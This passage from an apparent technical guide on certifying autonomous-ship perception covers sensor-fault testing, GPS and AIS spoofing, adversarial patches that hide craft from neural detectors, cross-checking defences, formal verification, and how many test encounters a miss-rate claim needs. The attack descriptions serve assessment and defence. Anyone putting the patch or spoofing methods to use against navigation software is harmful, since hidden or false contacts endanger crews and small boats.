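5% × (50% × 50%) + 95% × (2.6% × 2.6%) = 1.25% + 0.07% = 1.3%

This is about five times the developer's figure. On a ship that meets 40 such boats a year on a collision course, both sensors would miss the same boat about once every two years instead of once every ten. Almost all of these joint misses happen in rain, when both sensors miss 25 per cent of boats. If the sensors tend to miss the same boats in rain, perhaps the smallest ones, the overall rate of joint misses could reach 2.6 per cent.

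A condition that impairs several sensors at once is a shared cause of failure. Liu and colleagues' review of restricted visibility reports that rain interferes with ordinary cameras, thermal cameras, lidar and both bands of ship's radar. AIS is the exception, but it does not detect a wooden boat that has no transmitter. Adding a thermal camera would therefore help more at night than in heavy rain.

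Sensors on the ship may also fail together because they share a power supply, a clock or a computer. Two detectors trained on pictures from the same harbours may both fail on an outrigger canoe. An error in the ship's heading is harder to notice because it rotates the radar and camera detections by the same angle, so their positions for another boat still match but are both wrong. Comparing the detections with the charted position of a buoy, or with the positions that ships transmit by AIS, would reveal the error.

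The developer should measure how often the sensors miss the same boat by running them all through the same encounters and recording which ones detected each boat. Multiplying the sensors' separate miss rates is acceptable as a first estimate, but not as the basis for approval.

### Removing, delaying, freezing and biasing sensors

A developer can test many sensor faults by replaying a recording with the fault added. The boats and weather stay the same, so any change in the tracks comes from the fault. The table lists four basic faults.

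| Fault | How to add it | What may go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete one sensor's data from a chosen moment | The track ends, or continues on prediction alone | Miss rate, and how long the track stays accurate |
| Delay | Deliver the data late, with correct and then with wrong time stamps | Position errors during turns; double tracks | Position error, NEES and double tracks |
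| Freezing | Repeat the last image or radar sweep | New boats do not appear | Time until the software reports the fault |
| Bias | Rotate the detections by 1, 2 and 5 degrees | One boat becomes two, or two become one | Wrong matches and NEES |

Delayed data with correct time stamps test whether the tracker can insert old information at the right point in time. Wrong time stamps give the tracker no direct sign that the data are late, so the developer should test the two cases separately.

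A frozen camera image is easy to overlook because data keep arriving at the normal rate. Every object in the image stays at the same bearing from the ship. On a steady course, a constant bearing is the classic sign of a collision risk, so the navigation system might turn to avoid boats that have already passed. If the wooden boat came into view after the image froze, the camera will not show it.

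With a camera, radar, lidar and AIS, the four faults give 16 single tests. The six pairs of sensors, each with 16 combinations of faults, add another 96. The developer can manage this number with recorded data, and can first test the pairs whose faults have a plausible common cause, such as losing the camera and radar together in rain. The ship's own heading and position sensors belong in the programme too, because every conversion from a bearing to a chart position depends on them.

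A system can pass a test either by keeping its miss rate, false alarm rate and accuracy within the limits, or by recognising in time that it has left its operational design domain and raising an alert. A camera that stops sending data should be easy to recognise, but a two-degree misalignment is harder, so it is useful for an assessor to request the size of the largest error that the software fails to report.

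### Trials on the water

The removal test can show that tracking improves when a working sensor is taken away. Larsen and Mathiassen (2026) found this in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, using data from an unmanned vessel of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Its radar made 0.8 sweeps per second and covered distances from 50 to 1,612 metres, except in a blind sector behind the vessel. Its lidar made ten scans per second but was reliable only to 50 metres. Precise satellite receivers on the moving vessels provided the ground truth.

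The tracks were scored with HOTA, a measure out of 100 that combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps the same identity for each. One tracker scored 74.3 with radar alone and 42.0 with radar and lidar together. In a recording with vessels at mixed distances, its score fell from 85.6 to 10.1.

The tracker used a detection probability of 40 per cent for each sensor, wherever the vessel was. Each lidar scan without a detection therefore multiplied the track's weight by 0.6, even when the vessel was far beyond the lidar's range. About twelve scans arrived between two radar sweeps, which reduced the weight to about 0.002 of its earlier value. The track had almost disappeared before the radar could detect the vessel again.

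Larsen and Mathiassen corrected this by specifying in the tracker where each sensor could detect vessels. The score rose to 80.1, and to 81.4 when they also specified where false detections were likely. Average GOSPA fell from 49.2 metres with the faulty fusion to 27.1, compared with 32.7 for radar alone. The trial covered only two scenarios, and the settings reflected the known layout of those sensors, so the gain may differ elsewhere. But the cause of the failure is clear from the arithmetic, and it could affect any ship that combines a fast short-range sensor with a slow long-range one. A coverage map made in clear weather could bring the problem back in rain, when the real chance of detection falls and the tracker again gives missed detections too much weight.

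Researchers using the Norwegian experimental ferry milliAmpere designed their trials around situations that confuse trackers. Autoferry's *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset* contains nine scenarios from these trials, recorded on 4 and 5 May 2021 with radar, lidar, and ordinary and infrared cameras. The reference boats were a leisure craft, a research vessel and a water-jet boat. In one scenario, the leisure craft follows directly behind the research vessel, hidden from the ferry's sensors. When the research vessel turns away, the tracker has to establish a new track quickly. In other scenarios, two boats travel side by side and the radar may merge their echoes.

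*Heterogeneous multi-sensor tracking for an autonomous surface vehicle in a littoral environment* (2022) used these data and concluded that no single sensor was sufficient across both test areas. *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019), an earlier Norwegian study by Helgesen, Brekke and colleagues, found a trade-off between starting tracks quickly and avoiding false ones. It also found that cameras helped when radar echoes merged. The scenarios are good models for an approval test, but the milliAmpere recordings were made on two partly cloudy days, so they do not test the common causes of failure that bad weather creates. The Danish ferry study described earlier concerns detection and gives little evidence about tracking.

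*Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) tested whether software should choose between sensors, using a lidar and a camera on shore to track an inflatable boat in Ayia Napa marina, Cyprus. The lidar was more accurate nearby, and the camera could still track the boat at distances where the lidar had lost it. Repeatedly selecting the more informative sensor gave a good compromise between accuracy and continuity. Because the trial used one boat and fixed sensors, it did not test two of the main difficulties on a ship, which are matching detections to several vessels and correcting for the ship's own motion.

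### What the NavEYE trial measured

Liu and colleagues tested NavEYE's matching on 135 minutes of camera, radar and AIS data that they collected on a voyage through open water, narrow channels and ports near Zhoushan in China. They checked 75,781 pairs of AIS and radar reports by hand. Of the pairs NavEYE matched, 83.3 per cent were correct, and it found 79.9 per cent of the true pairs. A missed pair can leave one ship in the list twice, and a wrong pair can merge two ships into one.

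The gate helps explain the errors, because the published settings let an AIS report and a radar echo pass when they are up to 0.9 nautical miles apart in latitude, provided that their speeds and courses agree. Matching on position alone gave only 62.9 per cent correct pairs, and adding speed and course produced the rest of the improvement. If the radar loses a ship's echo, the software may therefore match the ship's AIS report to the echo of a smaller boat travelling in the same direction. The boat then disappears from the list even though the radar has detected it.

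These tracks were correctly matched to camera images in 96.5 per cent of cases in open water but 74.9 per cent in narrow channels. Liu and colleagues used different matching weights and limits for open water, channels and ports. On a working ship, a person or the software would have to select the right settings, and the developer would have to test what happens when the selection is wrong.

Liu and colleagues measured position errors by putting a satellite logger on one 62-metre ferry. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives more weight to large errors, was 215 metres for radar alone, 87 for AIS alone and 70 for NavEYE. It was 78 metres for a standard Kalman filter, so NavEYE's own weighting method added a modest improvement. Because the test used only one ferry on a regular route, it provides little evidence of how accurately NavEYE would track small craft.

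The published weights also probably contain a misprinted exponent. They set the variance of an AIS position at 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and that of a radar position at 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ or more. These values would give the radar at most about 0.01 per cent of the weight, although the design is supposed to rely more on radar at close range. An assessor should check such constants in the installed software, because an error of this size there would make the fused position almost a copy of the AIS position. Prasad and colleagues deliberately proposed giving AIS the highest weight in all weather, which is risky when ships can transmit false positions.

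Liu and colleagues also simulated the loss of each source. When AIS disappeared and the software switched directly to radar, the position jumped by 210 metres and deviated by an average of 144 metres during the gap. NavEYE's gradual transition reduced these figures to 23 and 38 metres. When radar disappeared, the gradual transition reduced the jump from 62 to 22 metres and the average deviation from 33 to 6 metres.

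The benefit does not last long. The weight of the old fused track falls as e^(−0.5t), so if t is in seconds, it is 8 per cent after five seconds and less than 1 per cent after ten. The track then follows the radar again, including its errors. A smooth transition helps steering, but the stated uncertainty must grow during it, or the navigation system will rely on the poorer position as much as it did on the earlier one. The tests removed one source at a time, in normal visibility, and did not include frozen or misaligned sensors.

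### Fusing finished tracks or raw data

*Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2024) distinguishes early fusion, which feeds raw data from all sensors into one learned model, from late fusion, which processes each sensor's data separately and then combines the results. Mid-level fusion combines intermediate features. NavEYE's combination of AIS and radar reports is late fusion. Helgesen and colleagues fed each sensor's detections into a shared tracker. This approach also keeps the individual detections available for inspection.

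Late fusion is easier to examine. If the wooden boat is missing from the final list, an assessor can check the radar's and camera's lists to find out whether a detector missed it or the matching step lost it. The gate, the variances and the deletion rule are written down as numbers, so the assessor can change one and repeat the test. The detectors themselves may still be neural networks that nobody can inspect in this way.

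The disadvantage of late fusion is that each sensor's detector discards weak signals before the software can combine them. Suppose a small boat's signal is two standard deviations above the average noise in both the radar and the camera, and each detector has a threshold of three. Each detector will find the boat 16 per cent of the time, and at least one will find it 29 per cent of the time. A system that adds the raw signals and applies the same three-standard-deviation threshold to the sum would find it 43 per cent of the time, with fewer false alarms. This calculation assumes perfect alignment and independent noise, which a moving ship will not achieve, but it shows why early fusion is attractive for detecting small boats.

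Combining finished tracks can also create overconfidence. If two tracks share the same heading error, averaging them does not reduce it. A formula that treats their errors as independent would still halve the stated variance, which would double the NEES.

In early fusion, one network may learn both to detect objects and to combine the sensors. Osterburg and colleagues note that the consistency of fully learned trackers is hard to assess because their workings are hidden. A network trained only with every sensor working may also react unpredictably when one is missing, since a blank camera image is an unfamiliar input. Some MULTIAQUA entries scored poorly at night, which suggests that a network will not necessarily rely on the best remaining sensor.

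An assessor can measure misses, false tracks and normalised estimation error squared (NEES) at the output, and can remove or freeze any input. These tests work on both early and late fusion, so a regulator does not have to prefer either design. Certification depends more on them with early fusion, because there are fewer intermediate results to check. The developer would need to test more combinations of faults and weather, or run a simple radar tracker alongside the network and investigate each vessel that only one of them reports.

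## False signals, altered images and mathematical guarantees

A camera can freeze or slip out of alignment regardless of what the tracker is doing, whereas an attacker can choose the moment and the input that the software handles worst. A low miss rate under random faults is therefore weak evidence of performance under attack. An attacker can interfere with the object list through satellite positioning, AIS or a vessel's appearance in the camera image.

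### Jammed and forged satellite positions

Jamming blocks satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces the signals with stronger counterfeits, so the receiver reports a false position while appearing to work normally. Spoofing is harder to detect because software can easily detect a missing position, but a false one looks like normal output.

A false position does not change the distance and bearing that the radar measures. AIS is more vulnerable because the software compares the positions that other ships broadcast with the cargo ship's own. If spoofing shifts the cargo ship's position 1 km north but not a nearby ferry's, the ferry appears 1 km too far south. If one transmitter gives every receiver in the area the same false position, all the ships with AIS appear to be at the cargo ship's own position.

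The wooden boat carries no AIS, but spoofing can still hide it. If the software uses a chart to discard radar echoes from land, a 1 km position error may make it discard the boat's echo as part of the shore.

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues looked for spoofing in AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and positions more than 5 km from a Kalman filter's prediction. They found 17,936 anomalous episodes, with a median length of 40 minutes, and 31 areas where the anomalies affected many ships. At least 22 of these areas showed strong evidence of spoofing. One of them, in the Red Sea, already had these anomalies in January 2025. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground there in May after a spoofing incident.

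These figures are a lower bound, because the method ignores displacements of less than 5 km. It would miss an error of 1 km, which is more than half the distance at which the cargo ship has to detect a drifting boat.

Interference has since affected many more ships. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the Iran war, it disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf, according to figures from the shipping intelligence firm Windward cited in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day and 124,235 affected vessels in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (PortNews). Windward and the Raymaker study measured different things, so their figures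 cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

GPS interference also occurs outside war zones, so excluding those zones from the ODD does not solve the problem. *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (Dagens PS, 2026) reports that a measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had recorded 30 cases of jamming and spoofing by the time of publication, compared with 16 in all of 2025. One cargo ship had no proper GPS signal for a whole day between Gdańsk and Gotland. Off Los Angeles, the AIS positions of at least seven ships jumped on the night of 29 January 2026, and one ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) quotes harbour committee minutes that give a GPS test as the likely cause.

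### False AIS messages

Spoofing makes ships broadcast false positions without their crews intending it. A crew can also deliberately falsify its own ship's AIS messages, and an outsider can transmit messages for a ship that does not exist. Raymaker and colleagues excluded anomalies that affected only one vessel, so their counts do not show how common these last two practices are.

The cause is also hard to identify from AIS data alone. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) lists duplicate identity numbers, communication faults and faulty sensors as other explanations for a single vessel's strange track. The detection tool in *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) flagged events near Amsterdam and Stockholm that may be data errors.

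Dagens PS warns that interference can make a ship appear to be on a collision course when it is not, and a forged message can do the same. In either case, the software needs to recognise that no radar echo or camera detection supports the report before the autonomous vessel turns to avoid a false collision and heads towards a real boat.

### Patterns that fool a detector

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make a neural network miss or misidentify the object that carries it. The designer repeatedly adjusts the pattern's colours to lower the network's score for that object.

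In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested such patches on images of small uncrewed attack craft seen from the shore. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the patches hid 6 of 33 craft from a small model and 8 of 35 from a larger one. Against a detector of a different design, they hid 5 to 8 per cent of the craft. None of 420 attempts made a detector label the craft as a harmless type. This does not rule out mislabelling, since Reifschneider cites earlier work in which a patch caused a car to be labelled a "bus" in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

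The experiment was fairly realistic for a digital one. The patches used printable colours, and the tests varied the viewing angle, blur, glare, spray and sea state. But Reifschneider only added the patches to images and never put one on a boat. The tests also included only craft at least 32 pixels across in their smaller dimension. With the narrow zoom camera described earlier, the wooden boat doesn't reach that height until it is about 1.3 km away, but the software has to detect it at 3.4 km when it approaches at 10 knots. At that distance, a patch covering a third of the boat's height would be about four pixels high, probably too few for a detailed pattern to survive haze and ship motion.

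Patches seem to work best when detection is already poor. In Reifschneider's tests, severe glare or spray raised miss rates by up to 22 percentage points, after he excluded images in which the weather alone hid the craft. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), a patch on a wheelhouse hid a vessel that the detector had found with only 0.57 confidence in rain and waves. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) reports relatively low success against ships in overhead images, partly because a patch covers little of a large hull, and does not test printed patches. Developers who test patches should therefore include tests in bad weather.

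False AIS signals are probably a more pressing threat to a cargo ship than altered images. Sending them requires only a radio transmitter, whereas people in a small boat have little reason to hide from a ship that might hit them.

### Cross-checking the sensors

It is difficult to deceive several sensors consistently. A patch does not remove a hull's radar echo, and a forged AIS message does not create one. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, measured how much protection this gives, using recordings from an uncrewed vessel near Plymouth. Separate neural networks detected contacts in the camera view and in images of the radar and AIS displays. The system then adjusted the confidence C of each contact:

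C_final = C_initial ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃, limited to the range 0 to 1

Each δ is a fixed amount that the system adds if the contact passes a check and subtracts if it fails. The system checks whether another sensor reports the contact, whether the positions agree, and whether the size given by AIS fits the radar echo. The size check is meant for cases such as a forged AIS signal that shows a tanker at the position of a real buoy.

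The table gives the mean squared error for contacts that did not exist. The correct confidence for these is zero, so lower is better.

| Attack | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that creates a false camera contact | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Small pixel changes that create false AIS and radar contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 |

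The defence worked far better against one false contact than against three or five, although Walter and colleagues suggest that it improves as the number rises. It did improve between three and five. An error of 0.51 corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.7 in a ship that isn't there. Several false contacts are probably harder to reject because a false AIS contact and a false radar contact can confirm each other, so a test with a single false ship would overstate the protection. Compressing the images, which gave an error of 0.20, worked better against the small pixel changes than cross-checking did, but it can erase distant boats.

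This method can treat the wooden boat as it treats a patch. Suppose the camera detects the boat with a confidence of 0.6, the radar does not detect it, and each failed check subtracts 0.3. Two failed checks then reduce the confidence to zero. In 300 scenes without an attack, cross-checking lowered the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.12, but the errors varied more widely, as one would expect if some real contacts lost confidence.

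Software should therefore keep an unconfirmed contact in the object list and mark it as uncertain. The system tested near Plymouth does something similar by showing the lower score to a remote operator without blocking the contact. An Administration should still ask for small-boat miss rates with cross-checking on and off.

Checking behaviour against appearance has a drawback too, because it produces false alarms. Reifschneider compared each vessel's apparent type with its speed and its rate of approach to a protected site. When simulated craft disguised as pleasure boats attacked directly at 15 to 20 knots, the rate-of-approach check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of the attacks. But the two checks together also flagged 12.3 per cent of real encounters with pleasure boats.

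The ship's own position also needs a cross-check, for instance against radar distances to charted landmarks. The Swedish Maritime Administration recommends at least two independent ways of fixing a position, and on a ship without a crew the software has to provide them. According to PortNews, ClassNK extended its guidelines on advanced safety measures in October 2026 to ships with systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew.

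Developers can include false positions and false AIS messages in the replay tests they use for sensor faults. A trial with real interference needs a source of ground truth other than ordinary satellite receivers, because the interference may also corrupt the target boat's recorded position.

### What certified robustness means

An attack test can only show that the attacks someone tried did not work. Certified robustness goes further. It is a proof that no change to a particular input below a set size can alter the network's output. For an image x and a change δ, the proof covers every x + δ for which the size of δ is less than a radius R. One common measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image:

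‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + …)

The proof covers only whether the output changes and does not show that the output is correct. For example, a detector that reports an empty sea for every image is perfectly robust in this sense, because its output never changes.

Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain such a proof for a large network without analysing its internal workings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, cite a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for the technique. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The certified radius is:

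R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. pA is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01:

R = 0.125 × (2.326 − (−2.326)) = 0.58

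More noise or a clearer majority gives a larger radius, but too much noise hides the object. The two probabilities are estimated from a sample, so the result holds with a stated confidence, such as 95 per cent. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies gave the same answer, pA would be only about 0.997 at that confidence, and the radius would be 0.69.

### Too small for fog and too large for a small boat

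A 1,920 by 1,080 colour image contains 6,220,800 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the whole image becomes brighter by 0.01, the size of the change is:

0.01 × √6,220,800 = 24.9

The largest uniform change within the certified radius is 0.00023 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about 6 per cent of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Haze that blocked only 2 per cent of the light, and was brighter than the scene by 0.5, would add 0.01 to every value. This change is 43 times the certified radius, although a person would hardly notice it. A proof for this radius therefore gives almost no assurance about fog or glare.

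For a small boat, the same radius is too large. At one nautical mile, the wooden boat seen from the side covers about nine pixels in the 60-degree camera, or 27 colour values. If each value differs from the surrounding water by 0.1, removing the boat changes the image by 0.1 × √27 = 0.52, which is less than the radius of 0.58. A network certified at that radius to report a boat in this image would also have to report one after the boat was removed, so no network that distinguishes the boat from empty water can have that certificate. High certified radii for images of large ships are therefore not evidence of robustness for small boats.

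### Formal verification of networks

The other main approach analyses the network itself. A verification tool starts with the permitted range of each input value and calculates the possible range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the tool divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again, which can take a very long time.

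*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on a wide range of tasks. The table lists some of the tasks that involve images, though the tools did not necessarily solve all of them.

| Network | Input | Changes to cover |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 150,528 values | From a single pixel to all of them |
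| Vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 32 × 32 pixels | Up to 1/255 in every value |
| Cut-down YOLOv2 object detector | 52 × 52 pixels | Small changes to the pixels |
| Classifiers of indoor objects, up to 7.4 million parameters | 32 × 56 pixels | Camera movements such as 0.01 mm, or rotations such as 0.00025 degrees |

Parameter count is a poor guide to usefulness, because input size and the permitted change matter as much. On TinyImageNet, a standard set of small pictures, specially trained networks classified 41 to 42 per cent of images correctly and were both correct and provably stable on about 28 per cent, for changes of up to 1/255 in each value. In 60,000 proof attempts across several networks, the leading tool left 5 per cent unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

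Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they output many boxes, each with a position and a score. For the YOLOv2 detector, the proof requires only that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence, and it does not limit the number of false objects. A full camera image has 767 times as many pixels as the image in this task. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) already used the same image size as this task.

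The tools can also be wrong. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning tool and 94 from the fourth-placed tool. A proof in a certification file therefore needs an independent check.

### Proofs about movement, weather and several sensors

A more practical approach limits the proof to changes that could happen. Rotation, for example, alters many pixels, but a single angle describes it. The developer can divide the range of angles into small steps, certify the image at each step and show that the certified regions cover the angles in between.

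The same idea makes the brightness problem manageable. A radius of 0.58 covers a uniform brightness change of 0.00023 in either direction, so about 215 steps would cover every increase from 0 to 0.1. With 1,000 noisy copies at each step, one image would require about 215,000 runs of the network.

Huang and colleagues used this method to certify detectors that combine a camera with lidar. In a driving simulator, they rotated the car ahead by up to 30 degrees either way, or placed it between 10 and 15 metres away. The camera images measured 64 by 87 pixels. For rotation, they used steps of 0.1 degrees, which required 600,000 noisy samples per scene. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how the image changes within each step, which they checked by experiment.

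Combining sensors helped in some cases, but the results depended heavily on how they were combined. Over the full range of rotation, one camera-lidar detector was guaranteed to detect the car in all 62 scenes, but its box could not be certified to overlap the true one by at least half in any of them. A second camera-lidar detector achieved 50 per cent for detection and 53 per cent for box overlap. A camera-only detector achieved 76 per cent for detection and zero for overlap, and a lidar-only detector achieved zero for both. An Administration should therefore ask for separate proofs of detection and position.

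The image changes most relevant to ship motion come from camera rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns homographies, a class of image changes that includes these. Judging by the indoor camera task in the competition, such proofs may be far from conditions at sea, since a ship pitching at 2 degrees per second turns through 0.00025 degrees in about an eighth of a millisecond.

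Huang and colleagues expect their method to extend to any change that a few fixed parameters describe. The haze formula and a standard blur formula would qualify. Another option is to attach a generative model to the network and verify the two together. The competition includes one such task, where a generator distorts handwritten digits. Either way, the proof covers only the images that the formula or generator can produce.

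### What a proof can add to a certification file

Proofs are most useful for small components with few inputs. One of the competition's older tasks uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. For networks of this size, a tool can examine a whole region of possible situations, not just small changes to individual images. On a ship, a small network might decide whether an AIS report and a radar echo belong to the same vessel, based on differences in position, speed and course. A developer could try to prove that the network never matches a report and an echo more than a stated distance apart, which would help prevent a small boat's echo from being attributed to another ship.

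Proofs can supplement the camera detector's measured miss rate by showing how stable its output is under sensor noise and other very small changes. If the share of provably stable images fell after retraining, that would be a reason to investigate the new version. When a tool finds a change that makes the detector stop detecting a boat, the developer has a specific failure to correct.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn such results into a failure rate by combining evidence of robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. For example, if 95 per cent of inputs have a failure probability of 0.1 per cent and the other 5 per cent have one of 4 per cent, the overall probability is about 0.3 per cent. Dong and colleagues also argue that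 the proportion of small changes that cause a failure is more useful than knowing only whether any do, because some risk is accepted in every practical application. Their method is for classifiers, so a developer would have to adapt it to detectors and encounters.

An Administration that receives a proof should ask which software version and images it covers, and how large a change it permits in physical terms, such as degrees of rotation or metres of visibility. The developer should report unresolved cases as unproven and give separate results for small boats. If the proof relies on randomised smoothing, it applies only to the smoothed detector, so the ship has to run that version. The winning small-computer entry in the 2026 MaCVi contest processed 66.5 images per second. At that speed, processing 1,000 noisy copies of one image for smoothing would take 15 seconds, during which the cargo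 ship would travel 93 metres.

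## How many encounters a test must contain

Under the specimen requirement, the software may miss up to 5 per cent of small boats, and the developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is no higher. The developer can do this only by counting encounters, and the number needed rises steeply as the permitted miss rate falls.

### From no misses to a miss rate

If software has a true miss rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, software exactly at the limit must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of such luck:

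(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, n encounters without a miss give an upper bound on p of about 3/n. The table gives exact numbers, including those for tests that allow one or two misses.

| Miss rate claimed | No misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
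| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A ship that meets 40 small boats on a collision course each year would need 18 months to collect 59 encounters and 75 years to collect 2,995. Developers can stage encounters with hired boats or add simulated ones. Road vehicles have the same problem on a larger scale. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that showing very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

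Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that the probability of particular software meeting the limit depends on what the assessor knew beforehand as well as the test results. A pass at 95 per cent confidence therefore does not mean that the software has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit.

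A test that allows no misses needs fewer encounters but often fails good software. Software with a true miss rate of 2 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of completing 59 encounters without a miss. A test of 208 encounters that allows up to five misses supports the same 5 per cent claim, and the same software has a 76 per cent chance of passing it.

The developer has to choose one of these tests before the trial starts. Suppose it plans 59 encounters, sees one miss, and then extends the trial to 93 because the table allows one miss there. This gives software that misses 5 per cent of encounters, the limit, a second opportunity to pass, and raises its overall probability of passing from 4.8 to 7.5 per cent.

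Tests for false alarms are measured in hours of operation rather than encounters. To show that the software meets a limit of one false alarm an hour, a test needs at least three hours with no false alarms, or ten hours with no more than four. Both figures assume that false alarms occur independently, which is doubtful when one patch of rough sea can produce a dozen.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

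Twenty encounters of 500 frames each produce 10,000 frames. If the software detected the boat in all of them, and the frames were independent trials, the result would support a miss rate below 0.03 per cent. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so success in one makes success in the next very likely.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data like these:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

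N is the total number of frames, m is the number in each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. With ρ = 0.5:

10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.5) = 39.9

The 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. Doubling the frame rate would raise that number only from 39.92 to 39.96.

The specimen requirement counts boats, and the trial had only 20, so even 40 is too high a count. Twenty encounters without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below 14 per cent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) also use a unit larger than a single sensor reading. Their unit is one decision by a car's safety monitor, and they warn that successive decisions may still be related.

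Encounters can be related too. Ten boats met on one hazy morning share the haze, and a ship on a fixed route may meet the same fishing boat every day. Salako and Zhao use a model with a second quantity, λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n encounters without a miss becomes:

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If p is 5 per cent and λ is 50 per cent, the chance of passing the 59-encounter test by luck rises from 4.8 to 20 per cent. The developer would need 112 encounters to bring it back below 5 per cent.

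Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify after a run without failures. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, that confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero as the run grew longer, because a very long clean run can also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout. At sea, a calm summer could produce such a run. Sixty encounters with many different boats over 30 days are therefore better evidence than 60 collected in one busy weekend.

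### A separate claim for every condition

In the imaginary trial of 1,000 encounters described earlier, only 30 involved small boats at dusk, and the software missed 12 of them. Even if it had detected all 30, the result would have supported only the claim that the miss rate for that group is below 9.5 per cent. The other 970 encounters do not strengthen this claim unless the developer shows that detection works equally well in both groups.

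A separate 5 per cent claim for each of the 144 combinations of object size, light, visibility and sea state counted earlier would take 144 × 59 = 8,496 encounters. A 1 per cent claim for each would take 43,056. Software with a true miss rate of 1 per cent in every combination would still be likely to fail about 64 of the 144 tests if each used 59 encounters and allowed no misses.

Luck matters more if the developer may drop the combinations that fail from the ODD and keep the rest. Suppose 40 combinations have true miss rates just above 5 per cent. About two of them will pass by chance and stay in the ODD. To keep the overall chance of any such error to 5 per cent, the developer would need 156 encounters per combination, or 22,464 in total. This correction is unnecessary if approval requires every combination to pass, because a single failed combination then blocks approval.

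Nobody will stage that many encounters, so the developer has to merge combinations and justify each merger. A test at the lowest permitted visibility can reasonably represent clearer air, with a few encounters in clearer air as a check. Merging dusk with daylight would be much harder to justify. Large ships in daylight need a very low limit, but they are common and carry AIS, so recordings from a busy shipping lane can supply thousands of encounters.

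### Weighting failures by expected use

An overall miss rate also depends on the operational profile, that is, how often each condition occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine it with failure rates in three steps. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the failure rate λᵢ in each, and weight it by Opᵢ, the probability that an input in use falls in that cell:

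λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

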